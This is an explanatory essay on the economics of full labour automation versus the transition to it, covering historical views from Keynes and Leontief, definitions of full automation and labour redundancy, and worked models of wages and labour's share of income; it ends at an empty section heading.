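# Full automation of labour and how it differs from the transition to it

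## Where the question comes from and the economics it needs

People often discuss full automation and the transition to it as if they were the same. In the transition, machines do a growing share of the work, but some economically relevant tasks still need people. Under full automation, no production depends on human labour. A translator who loses her clients to software during the transition can retrain, say as a nurse, and earn a wage that depends on the demand for nurses and the supply of them. Under full automation, she has nothing to retrain for because machines can do the nursing too, and her income may have to come from something other than a wage. Economists' models can give opposite results for the two cases, so it matters which one an argument is about.

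### From Keynes to a future without work

Fear of machines taking jobs goes back at least to the Luddites, the English textile workers who wrecked knitting machines in the 1810s. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the transition from its outcome. He accepted that ways of saving labour were arriving faster than new uses for it, which he called technological unemployment, but he thought this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that over a hundred years growth would raise the standard of life in progressive countries between four and eight times, and that mankind would solve its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, and he left aside the wish to outdo one's neighbours.

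Keynes imagined something short of full automation, in which people would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He expected them to work less because they would have enough. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a Conversable Economist blog essay on the history of such predictions, objects that technology also produces new goods that people want, and that few Americans would accept the housing or medicine of the 1930s in exchange for a short week. Keynes also supposed that everyone would be "on the average, eight times better off", without asking how a person whose labour nobody wanted to buy would get a share of the gains.

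Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, compared workers with the farm horses that tractors had replaced in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), which drew on his testimony to the US Congress. He developed the comparison in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). Economists often said that workers who lost jobs in one industry would find them in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief thought this no more certain than that horses no longer needed for farming and haulage would find some other productive use. He also argued that accepting lower wages would protect workers only for a while. Farmers could delay buying tractors by feeding their horses less, but tractors kept improving, and there was a limit to how much farmers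 could cut the horses' rations.

He thought workers differed from horses because workers vote. In a 1982 *Scientific American* article, which Conversable Economist quotes at length, he described full automation as a sudden return to Paradise. All goods would be produced without work, but nobody would earn a wage, and until governments found new ways to pay people, "everyone would starve in Paradise". In the 1983 chapter, however, he called creative imagination the only human faculty that machines seemed unable to replace.

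Leontief badly misread his own time. He saw a chronic rise in American unemployment from one business cycle to the next, and the rate did stay above 10 per cent from September 1982 to June 1983. It then fell, and has been 5.5 per cent or less in several periods since. Most economists now treat his comparison of workers to horses as discredited, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay that tries to rescue part of it. The failed forecast is not enough to justify rejecting the comparison. Leontief was wrong to take unemployment during the transition as a sign that the end state was near, but the unemployment rate in the decades since does not settle whether machines could ever do to workers what tractors did to horses.

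Korinek and Juelfs (2022) put the question in its modern form in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. They distinguish three worries that Leontief had combined: that new technology might lower wages, that machines might become able to replace any kind of labour, and that such machines might cost less than a worker needs to live on. Wages can fall while much human work remains. The third possibility, which they call the economic redundancy of labour, would leave people unable to survive on market wages. Much of the paper concerns how a society should share out work and income if these worries start to come true.

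### Tasks, substitutes and shares

Economists define a task as a unit of work that contributes to producing a good or service, and a job as a bundle of tasks. In a small bakery, the baker's job is to knead dough, shape loaves, watch the oven and serve customers. If a machine does the kneading, the baker still has a job and has more time for the other tasks.

Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. A second oven, for example, is worth more to a bakery that has a second baker to fill it. Inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as a kneading machine replaces kneading by hand. The same machine can be both. A kneading machine competes with workers who knead, but it makes workers who shape the dough more valuable because the dough arrives faster. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century over which effect is larger. *Industrial Innovation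 Destroying Jobs*, a Cato Institute article, recounts that David Ricardo came to believe machinery often injured labourers by shifting income from them to the owners of capital, and that Jean-Baptiste Say replied that machinery only makes labour more productive.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a firm swaps one input for another when their relative price changes. For machines and labour, and for small changes, it is

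elasticity = (% rise in machines used per worker) ÷ (% fall in the cost of machines relative to wages).

Suppose the bakery spends £1 on machines for every £1 of wages, and machines become 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, the bakery uses about 5 per cent more machinery per worker. That is less than the fall in price, so it now spends about 95p on machines for each £1 of wages. If the elasticity is 2, it uses about 23 per cent more machinery per worker, and spending on machines rises to about £1.11. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the extra machinery offsets the lower price and spending on machines stays at £1.

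The same arithmetic applies to the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital, land and other assets. If the bakery has £100,000 left after paying for flour and other supplies, and spends £60,000 of it on wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. Cheaper machines lower that share when the elasticity is above 1 and raise it when the elasticity is below 1. Pay can rise even as the share falls. If the bakery's income doubles to £200,000 and its wage bill rises to £100,000, the same bakers earn much more, but their share drops to 50 per cent. Labour's share of income has fallen in most countries in recent decades, according to research that Korinek and Juelfs cite.

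### Why earlier machines raised wages

Automating a task need not leave anyone permanently out of work, because the amount of work to do is not fixed. Economists call the belief that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. When automation makes bread cheaper, people buy more of it, and workers who lose their jobs become available for work that nobody previously found worth paying for. But this explains only why people found work again. Displaced workers looking for jobs push wages down, so the rise in pay over two centuries needs a further explanation.

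This happened because production still needed people. Steam engines took over physical effort, but people had to guide and maintain the machinery, which took more skill and judgement than the old work. Computers later took over routine information handling, and people moved to more varied mental tasks. Each time, machines made part of production cheap and plentiful, and the part that only humans could do became worth more. New tasks also appeared. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 63.5 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Workers took some of the gain as free time. Leontief put the average manufacturing week at 67 hours in 1870 and 42 in the mid-1940s, after which it barely changed.

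Korinek and Juelfs describe a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks in every period, yet wages grow without end. This result depends on the assumption that labour stays essential for the tasks not yet automated. Historical wage growth has also been uneven. Real wages of less educated Americans have stagnated or fallen in recent decades, and the research that Korinek and Juelfs cite attributes most of the declines to automation.

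Horses had the same protection for a long time. A horse on a towpath could pull about 50 times the weight it could pull on a road, yet demand for horses held up when England built its canals, because cheaper transport meant far more goods to move. Railways looked more threatening, as the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railway passengers and freight had to get to and from the station, and according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. By 1960 about three million horses were left.

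The railway had replaced horses in one task and created others for them, but the internal combustion engine could eventually do almost all of their work. The change took decades, and in 1940 a majority of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. The essay on horse employment illustrates the end of the process with a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with three acres to plough gains something by keeping the horse, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily upkeep, he is still better off without it. Human workers' labour has so far been worth well over their upkeep, but Korinek and Juelfs find no physical or economic law that guarantees it always will be. The expectation that it will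 rests on about 250 years of experience, and for most of history before that, living standards hardly rose.

### The labour market in late 2026

The clearest sign of AI in employment figures is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly as a substitute for human tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements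 workers. The paper does not present AI as the proven cause of the gap. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI arrived.

Hiring in France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, published for the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms, so the French figures point to lower turnover more than to a shrinking workforce. Youth hiring has also declined in Canada, but a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame, as MoneySense reported in *Little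 evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

Other American evidence gives even less cause for alarm. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. In a US Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Tabarrok (2026), who reports these results in *AI and Employment*, adds that only about 18 per cent of firms were using AI in any part of their business at the time. Because most firms had not yet adopted AI, the survey provides little evidence about what happens once they do.

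All of these figures describe a transition, and the methods behind them rely on one. The 19 per cent gap is between young people in exposed occupations and others whose work AI has affected less, and full automation would leave no such comparison group. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) divides the effect of a firm's adopting AI into a firm-wide productivity gain and a change in the tasks of particular kinds of worker. A productivity gain can raise demand for labour only if there are tasks left for people to do.

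So a change in the gap next year, in either direction, would not show whether full automation is coming. Young people shut out of office work may find other tasks, as displaced workers did before, or machines may take over those tasks too. Early hiring figures could look much the same in both cases, just as no one could have predicted from the number of American horses in 1900 that it would later fall. Better evidence would be whether machines can learn the tasks people still do, and how much it would cost to use machines instead.

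## What counts as full automation

A machine that can do a job may cost too much to use, and a machine cheap enough to use may still leave people with work. Discussions of full automation often run together five conditions:

1. Machines can do every task.
2. Firms use machines for every task.
3. Replacing a worker with a machine costs less than the worker needs to live on.
4. The labour share is close to zero.
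5. Nobody has a paid job.

Each of the first four can hold without the next. Imagine a country with a million workers, where a person needs £10,000 a year to live and the average wage is £35,000. An inventor builds a machine that can do anyone's job, but running one costs £1 million a year. Machines can now do every task, but hardly any firm buys one because workers cost far less.

Engineers then cut the cost to £30,000. Firms install machines in every line of work, and no worker can charge more than £30,000 for long, because a machine would do the same job for less. But people who accept that wage can work beside the machines and earn enough to live on.

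When the cost drops to £9,000, wages fall to match, and workers have to make up the shortfall from savings, relatives or the state. Yet labour's share of income may still be high while there are few machines. A million workers on £9,000 earn £9 billion. If machines, land and other assets also earn £9 billion, labour's share is half. If the owners then add machines until income from assets reaches £900 billion, labour's share falls to about 1 per cent, though all million workers may still have jobs.

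The last condition would also require people to give up paid work, which they might do gladly. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, a person with enough income from other sources is better off not working once her labour adds little. An end to paid work could therefore be a sign of wealth.

### What machines can do and what firms use them for

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds the gap between ability and use into his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). For each kind of work he writes

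work done = human labour + (compute ÷ α)

Compute is the hardware and running time that AI systems use, and α is the amount of compute needed to replicate one unit of a given kind of human work. If α is infinite, machines cannot do that work. AGI arrives when α is finite for every kind of work, so nursing would count as automatable even if one robot nurse needed a whole data centre. Restrepo includes physical work by assuming that computers can control the necessary machinery. He also assumes that enough extra compute could make up for the absence of a therapist's human touch.

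Firms may take a long time to automate the tasks that machines can do. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, models the share of tasks that machines could take over and the smaller share that firms have given them. In the model, the second share rises towards the first at a pace that depends on cost, profit and the difficulty of changing over, so near-complete adoption comes later than near-complete feasibility. Song's wider argument rests on the assumption that only human labour creates new value, but the distinction between feasibility and adoption does not depend on it.

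Estimates of the delay depend on assumptions about costs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, cite research on tasks that computer vision systems could already do. It found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That research covers a single kind of system, so it is weak evidence about general-purpose AI. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if a machine that replaces a worker costs $1 billion, the worker's subsistence costs $1,000, and the machine's cost halves every two years, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker after about 40 years.

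*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that firms often have to reorganise and redesign their processes, which adds to the expense of buying the machine. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that the economy changes when AI agents become good at coordinating with one another, and that skill at separate tasks is not enough. If agents passed every test of a single skill but still needed people to make them work as a company, coordination would be a task that machines could not yet do. Imas expects the effects of AI to show up in wages before they show up in employment, much as they do in the imaginary country when the machine's cost falls to £30,000.

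People might also keep some work because no machine can do it at any price. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) distinguishes this from work that is too expensive to automate. If compute is limited, people can keep essential work just because automating it is expensive. If compute grows without limit, they still keep it as long as at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. A country where people mend roofs because robots are too expensive already has machines that can do everything, while one where no robot can mend a roof is still in the transition, however good its software.

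### When labour becomes redundant

Korinek and Juelfs express their three concerns in terms of a production function F(ℓ, m), which gives the output an economy gets from an amount of labour ℓ and a quantity of machines m. The mildest, falling wages, requires only that new technology reduce the demand for labour at given prices. The next is perfect substitutability. For any amount of labour there is some extra quantity of machines, Δm, that would produce at least as much with no labour at all:

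F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m)

Nothing limits the size of Δm, so this is a purely technical condition. Economic redundancy adds a limit on cost:

Δm < c₀ℓ

Here c₀ is what a worker needs to live on, and one unit of machines costs 1 to use.

Wages can fall below subsistence even if machines cannot do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which somebody has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Labour is still essential, because production would stop without that person. But the job takes very little labour, and competition for it pushes the wage below what a person can live on. They call this weak redundancy. Under strong redundancy, machines do every task for less than a worker's subsistence costs. Weak redundancy depends on how many people want work as well as on technology. If the state pays more generous benefits, some people stop looking for jobs, and the wage for the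 rest may rise above subsistence even if the machines stay the same.

Labour can be redundant in either sense even when jobs are plentiful, because both definitions concern what jobs pay. Redundancy also depends on the cost of living. Better machines may make food and housing cheaper, and labour becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence. Some economists expect comparative advantage to protect workers, because a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at producing everything. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and does not usually address whether their output covers the cost of their subsistence.

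### Every task or every essential task

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define transformative AI as a set of algorithms with which unaided machines can do every economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", automate labour fully. This is a higher standard of ability than Restrepo's, which only requires machines to replicate human work. Neither definition limits cost, so a robot surgeon with the best record in the world could satisfy both even if it cost £1 billion a year to run and no hospital would buy it.

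Growiec and colleagues need less than this for their economic results. In their model, the decisive change comes when AI can do all essential tasks. A task is essential if output cannot keep growing without it, however much the economy does of the others. Restrepo calls these tasks bottleneck work and suggests energy production and logistics as examples. He expects the economy to automate all bottleneck work eventually, while people may keep some supplementary work that growth does not require, such as hospitality or crafts. People still earn wages in his end state, but labour's share of income approaches zero.

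Thompson and colleagues propose a looser definition, under which machines need only be able to do enough tasks for output to grow without limit. It allows for exceptions such as professional sport, where spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. This may be enough for a theory of growth, but it reveals little about workers, because an economy could meet the definition while many people still did jobs that machines could not do.

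### Automation breakaway

Somebody has to pay for each new round of machines, and at present part of the money comes from wages, through pension contributions and other saving. If automation reduces wages, it also reduces this source of investment and could stall. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when automation stops needing workers' savings. Their model contains ordinary physical capital and "artificial labour", AI and robots that do workers' tasks but that people can own and accumulate like factories. Automation breakaway occurs when

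saving from capital and artificial-labour income ≥ cost of maintaining and extending automation

Suppose a country has an income of £100 billion, of which £60 billion goes to workers and £40 billion to the owners of capital and artificial labour. Workers save 5 per cent of their income, or £3 billion, and owners save 30 per cent, or £12 billion. If maintaining and extending automation costs £14 billion a year, the owners' saving falls £2 billion short and automation depends on workers' saving. If £10 billion of income then moves from workers to owners, the owners save £15 billion, enough to cover this cost, and the country has reached breakaway. Half its income still goes to workers, and people may still do many essential tasks. Breakaway could come even if the latest automation slightly lowered total output, provided the owners' income rose enough.

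An economy can also automate nearly everything without reaching breakaway. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating at a given pace is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do, so the same pace costs 50 times as much when people do 1 per cent of tasks as when they do 50 per cent. Edhan and Hellman allow that the required pace may slow near the end, which would limit the cost. If it does not, paying for the last steps could require workers' savings just when wages are disappearing.

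Breakaway does not have to hurt workers either. More artificial labour always increases its owners' saving, but its effect on wages depends on how easily it replaces people. If physical capital earns a third of national income, adding artificial labour raises labour income when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 3 and lowers it when the elasticity is above 3. The model also classifies saving by the source of the income rather than by who receives it. A nurse's savings from her dividends count as machine saving, so breakaway does not determine how widely people share the returns.

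### Hard cases

Computers have played better chess than any human since around the turn of the century, yet people still make a living as professional players. Machines have taken over the player's task if it is to find good moves, but not if it is to provide a contest between two people, which no machine can ever do. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) calls such goods human-intrinsic, because the human performer is part of what the customer buys. If full automation had to include these tasks, it would be impossible by definition for as long as anyone paid to watch another person play. It makes more sense to treat them as a separate category, though possibly a large one. Forethought also raises the possibility that a few top entertainers could keep the labour share up while ordinary wages shrank to almost nothing as a share of income, so the labour share alone may not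 show how most workers are faring.

A law that requires judges to be human protects them in a similar way, except that legislators can repeal it. A country with such a law could still be fully automated in the technical sense, because machines might be able to judge cases even if courts may not use them. But the law could have an economic effect similar to that of a missing technology. If every large contract needed a human judge's approval and the number of contracts kept growing, judges' time would limit output. This would be unlikely if judicial work is supplementary, as Restrepo suggests it may be, but he stresses that his examples are only illustrative.

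Employment figures count a nanny but not a parent who does the same work for her own child. Every paid job could disappear while households still spent hours a day on cooking and care. If no machine could look after a small child, the economy would still depend on human labour, paid or unpaid. If machines could do it well, a parent could still choose to do it herself without making automation incomplete.

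A worker whose wage does not cover her food may be economically redundant even though she has a paid job. But her low wage does not prove that machines can do everything. People competing for the job of pressing the on-switch would be just as poor in an economy that could not run without them. A worker could also earn a decent living under full automation if the machines that could replace her were expensive enough.

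The owner of an automated factory who only decides what it should make may be working or may be collecting returns on her property. If a machine would choose equally well, her income comes from ownership. If her choices earn more than a machine's would, then deciding is a task that machines have not mastered. Growiec and colleagues include decision-making among the tasks AI does in their end state. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to set goals, verify what AI agents do and accept liability, because unchecked machine work could appear useful while damaging the economy. Verification is a task, so the transition is not over until machines can do it reliably. But people can set goals without working, as a restaurant customer does when she decides what the kitchen will cook.

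### Where the boundary lies

From here on, full automation means the state in which machines can do every economically relevant task, so that no production depends on human labour. A task is defined by its result, so work that needs a person only because a customer or a law insists on one does not count against full automation. The machines must also be affordable in the numbers required, which rules out the inventor's £1 million machine. Restrepo's closing remark that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed", suggests a test. People may still have jobs under full automation, even well-paid ones, so economic redundancy is a stronger condition.

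Occupations will not all be fully automated at the same time. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that each task is automated independently of the others. If a job has ten core tasks and machines do 90 per cent of all tasks, the chance that the job still needs a person is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. When machines do 99 per cent of tasks, the chance is about 10 per cent. Many jobs could therefore survive until late in the transition and then disappear quickly. A worker whose job has gone is still in the transition if she can move to one of the remaining tasks. If her skills suit none of them, her prospects already resemble those under full automation, except that the state can still support her by taxing other people's wages.

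The gap between countries may be even wider. A machine that costs £15,000 a year saves money where workers earn £35,000 but not where they earn £3,000, so poorer countries could go on employing people long after machines could replace them. Their workers would still have to compete with goods that machines made abroad. A rich country whose own farms, factories and hospitals could run without workers might still import clothes or metals that people elsewhere had produced. Its standard of living would then depend on human labour until machines could do that work too.

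## Why the last human tasks decide labour's share of income

In several economic models, people could earn most of the income just before machines took over the last tasks and almost none of it afterwards. People who did only 1 per cent of all tasks could therefore earn much more than 1 per cent of income, and lose nearly all of it when machines took over those tasks too.

The argument has four premises. First, the tasks left to people are essential. Second, the number of machines can grow, while the number of workers stays roughly fixed. Third, only people can do the remaining tasks. Fourth, a worker or a machine earns about what one more of its kind would add to output.

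As long as some tasks still need people, machines become cheap as they multiply, because the economy already has more than enough of what they do. Workers become expensive, because their work limits how much the economy can produce. If machines learn to do the remaining tasks too, no employer has to pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Because machines far outnumber workers, nearly all income then goes to the machines' owners.

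### A worked example

Imagine an economy with two tasks, making goods and checking them. If a is the amount of making and b the amount of checking, then

output = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of one half, so making and checking are complements, and both are essential. With b fixed at 1, output never reaches 2, however large a becomes. The economy has one unit of human labour and M machines, and each can do one unit of work.

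If people alone can check goods, machines do all the making, and

output = 2M ÷ (M + 1)

wage = 2M² ÷ (M + 1)²

labour share = M ÷ (M + 1)

With one machine, output is 1 and labour gets half of it. With 100 machines, output is 1.98, the wage is 1.96 and labour's share is 99 per cent. The remaining 0.02 goes to the machines' owners. Doubling the number of machines again would raise output only to 1.99, because goods would pile up waiting for people to check them.

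If machines can also check goods, the economy divides its 101 units of machines and labour evenly between the two tasks, with 50.5 on each, and output is 50.5. One more unit of labour now adds 0.5 to output, the same as one more machine, so the wage is 0.5 and labour's share is 1 per cent. Output has grown about 25-fold, while the wage has fallen by three-quarters.

In this example, machines go from doing half of the tasks to doing all of them. We can compare automating 99 per cent of tasks with automating 100 per cent by using an example with 100 equally important tasks, the same elasticity between them, and again one unit of human labour.

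| Machines | Output if one task needs people | Wage | Labour share | Output if no task needs people | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 50.5 | 25.5 | 50.5% | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 98 | 99% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001% |

With only 100 machines, labour's share hardly depends on whether the last task needs people. Each of the other 99 tasks gets about one machine, so human work is no scarcer than machine work and earns no more. With a million machines, the last task accounts for 99 per cent of income if people must do it. So when 99 per cent of tasks are automated, labour's share could be almost anything, depending on how plentiful machines are, whereas under full automation it is small in every row.

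### Spending moves to whatever stays scarce

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, people buy only somewhat more of them, and spending moves to sectors where productivity grows slowly, as in many services. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied it to automation. In their model, with an elasticity of one half,

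capital's income ÷ labour's income = (β ÷ (1 − β))² ÷ (K ÷ L)

Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, and going from 98 to 99 per cent of tasks roughly quadruples the ratio of capital's income to labour's. Adding more capital per worker lowers capital's share, because the price of what machines do falls faster than the quantity rises. When Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the two effects balanced. Capital's share rose from zero to about a third, leaving labour about two-thirds of income even though people were doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks.

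Computers have followed the same pattern. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 per cent (Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026). Households also spend far more on housing, transport or restaurant meals than on computers and software (AI Frontiers, *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*). This is good evidence that computing and other work have been complements. But it comes from decades when computers could not do most of that other work, so it does not rule out a different result once they can.

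Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output weak links, and they calculate how much an economy gains if machines become infinitely productive at everything else. With an elasticity of one half, doing all software tasks instantly and for free would raise American output by about 2 per cent, which is roughly software's share of the economy. If the same happened to cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by half, or by less than a fifth with their preferred elasticity of 0.3. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth speeds up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his case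 for expecting modest effects in the medium term.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate three futures. If 3 per cent of tasks are never automated, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and growth slows to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people themselves improve. If every task is automated within a finite time, capital's share rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes. If the automated share of tasks keeps approaching 100 per cent but never reaches it, capital's share stays at around 36 per cent.

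If machines keep improving at the pace they have in American business since 1950, growth in the three futures is indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A stable labour share during that time would therefore be weak evidence that it will remain stable. If machines everywhere improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth in the three futures would diverge within a few decades. The simulations depend on estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each year. If automation was actually half as fast as these estimates imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

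### People, software and hardware

Growiec and colleagues separate AI software from the hardware it runs on. Their model has the form

output = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including factories, robots and compute. H is human cognitive work, and AI is the work of AI software. G combines human and artificial thinking, and F combines the result with physical capital. Thinking and hardware are complements because production needs both instructions and a machine to carry them out. Whether people and AI are complements or substitutes within G changes over time.

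While some essential tasks still need people, the income shares approach

capital → c, labour → 1 − c, AI software → 0

where c is somewhere between 0 and 1. AI software becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing, while people move to the tasks that only they can do. The shares end up the same if AI is merely a tool for people, although output rises much further when AI can do some essential tasks alone.

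Labour's share settles below 100 per cent because investors stop adding machines once another would earn too little. In the two-task example, the hundredth machine adds only about 0.0002 to output. If investors want each machine to add at least 0.02, they stop at nine machines, and labour's share is then 90 per cent. It would rise further only if machines kept getting cheaper or better, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

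Once AI can do every essential task, the shares approach

capital → 1, labour → 0, AI software → 0

AI software earns nothing in an economy that it runs, because it can use whatever hardware is available. Compute and robots become the new bottleneck, so their owners receive the income. AI's share of income may rise sharply for a while before this happens. After that, owning the hardware matters more than owning the best model, which affects what a government would need to tax.

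This result would survive some monopoly power, because pay has to follow each input's contribution only roughly. A more serious limitation is that people in the model do only mental work. Machines do all the physical work, under human or AI direction, so the model does not separately represent the physical work of a nurse or plumber. Growiec and colleagues accept that a shortage of robots could benefit manual workers for a time.

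### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study whether machines multiply faster than human tasks disappear. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially, much as computing power has. All tasks are complements, and labour remains scarce as long as

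capital per worker > share of tasks that machines can do ÷ share that needs people

In an economy with ten units of capital per worker, once machines can do more than about 91 per cent of tasks, there are too few human tasks to occupy everyone. Some people then have to work alongside machines, and every worker earns the same as a unit of capital. In a calculation with an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85 per cent, even though people are still needed for roughly a tenth of tasks.

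Whether wages recover depends partly on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario there is no limit, and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep rising almost as fast. Two other scenarios assume a limit, which machines reach after 20 years in one and after five in the other. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave this range in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. A fourth scenario has a burst of automation followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first, but start to grow around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

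Wages can collapse even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow for ever if machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they collapse if automation is faster. Wages grow fastest when the rate is 9 per cent. These thresholds are only illustrative, since the same parameters imply that a fully automated economy would grow by 18 per cent a year. But it makes sense that wages would survive slower automation and not faster automation, because each round of automation needs new capital to go with it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, capital's share goes to 100 per cent because automation outweighs the Baumol effect, so labour loses its share even though the economy only gets closer to full automation and machines never reach the last task.

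Korinek and Suh argue that the complexity of the tasks humans can do has an upper limit because a human brain has finite computing capacity. This is a persuasive argument that a limit exists, but it does not establish how soon machines will reach it or what they will cost when they do. A society could also choose to keep some tasks for people.

The argument also assumes that the economy can keep adding machines, but machines may need land, minerals or energy in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh add such a resource to the business-as-usual scenario and give it 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always require people. The fixed resource holds back investment, so capital eventually fails to keep up with automation, and the scarce input belongs to the resource's owners instead of workers.

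### Tasks that growth can do without

Labour's high share before the end depends on the remaining tasks being essential. Suppose making and checking were substitutes, with an elasticity of 2 instead of one half. The formula becomes

output = ((√a + √b) ÷ 2)²

If only people can check and there are 100 machines, output is 30.25 and the wage is 2.75, but labour's share is 9 per cent. With 10,000 machines, the share falls to 1 per cent, although the wage rises to about 25. Labour's share can therefore approach zero while some work still needs people, and workers can become much richer as their share falls.

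In other models, too, pay can rise while labour's share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses the amount of capital per worker to derive the labour share at which average wages are highest. When labour's actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises the average wage. The paper estimates that industrialised countries are currently above that level, though automation could still widen inequality and cut wages in some sectors.

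Most measurements suggest that capital and labour are complements. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.3, and other estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Because firms can also change which tasks they automate, these figures should, if anything, overstate how easily one task replaces another. But they all come from economies where people did much of the work, and the tasks that machines learn last may be easier to do without than the average task today.

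Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Construction would soon stall if nobody could rewire buildings, but without professional sport, spectators might spend their money on films instead. If machines take over all the bottleneck work, as Restrepo expects, labour's share goes to zero even if many people keep their jobs. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that every task is essential, which is why a few per cent of human tasks are enough to give labour all the income in one of their scenarios. There is little direct evidence for either assumption, and the truth probably varies from task to task.

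### Whether new tasks keep appearing

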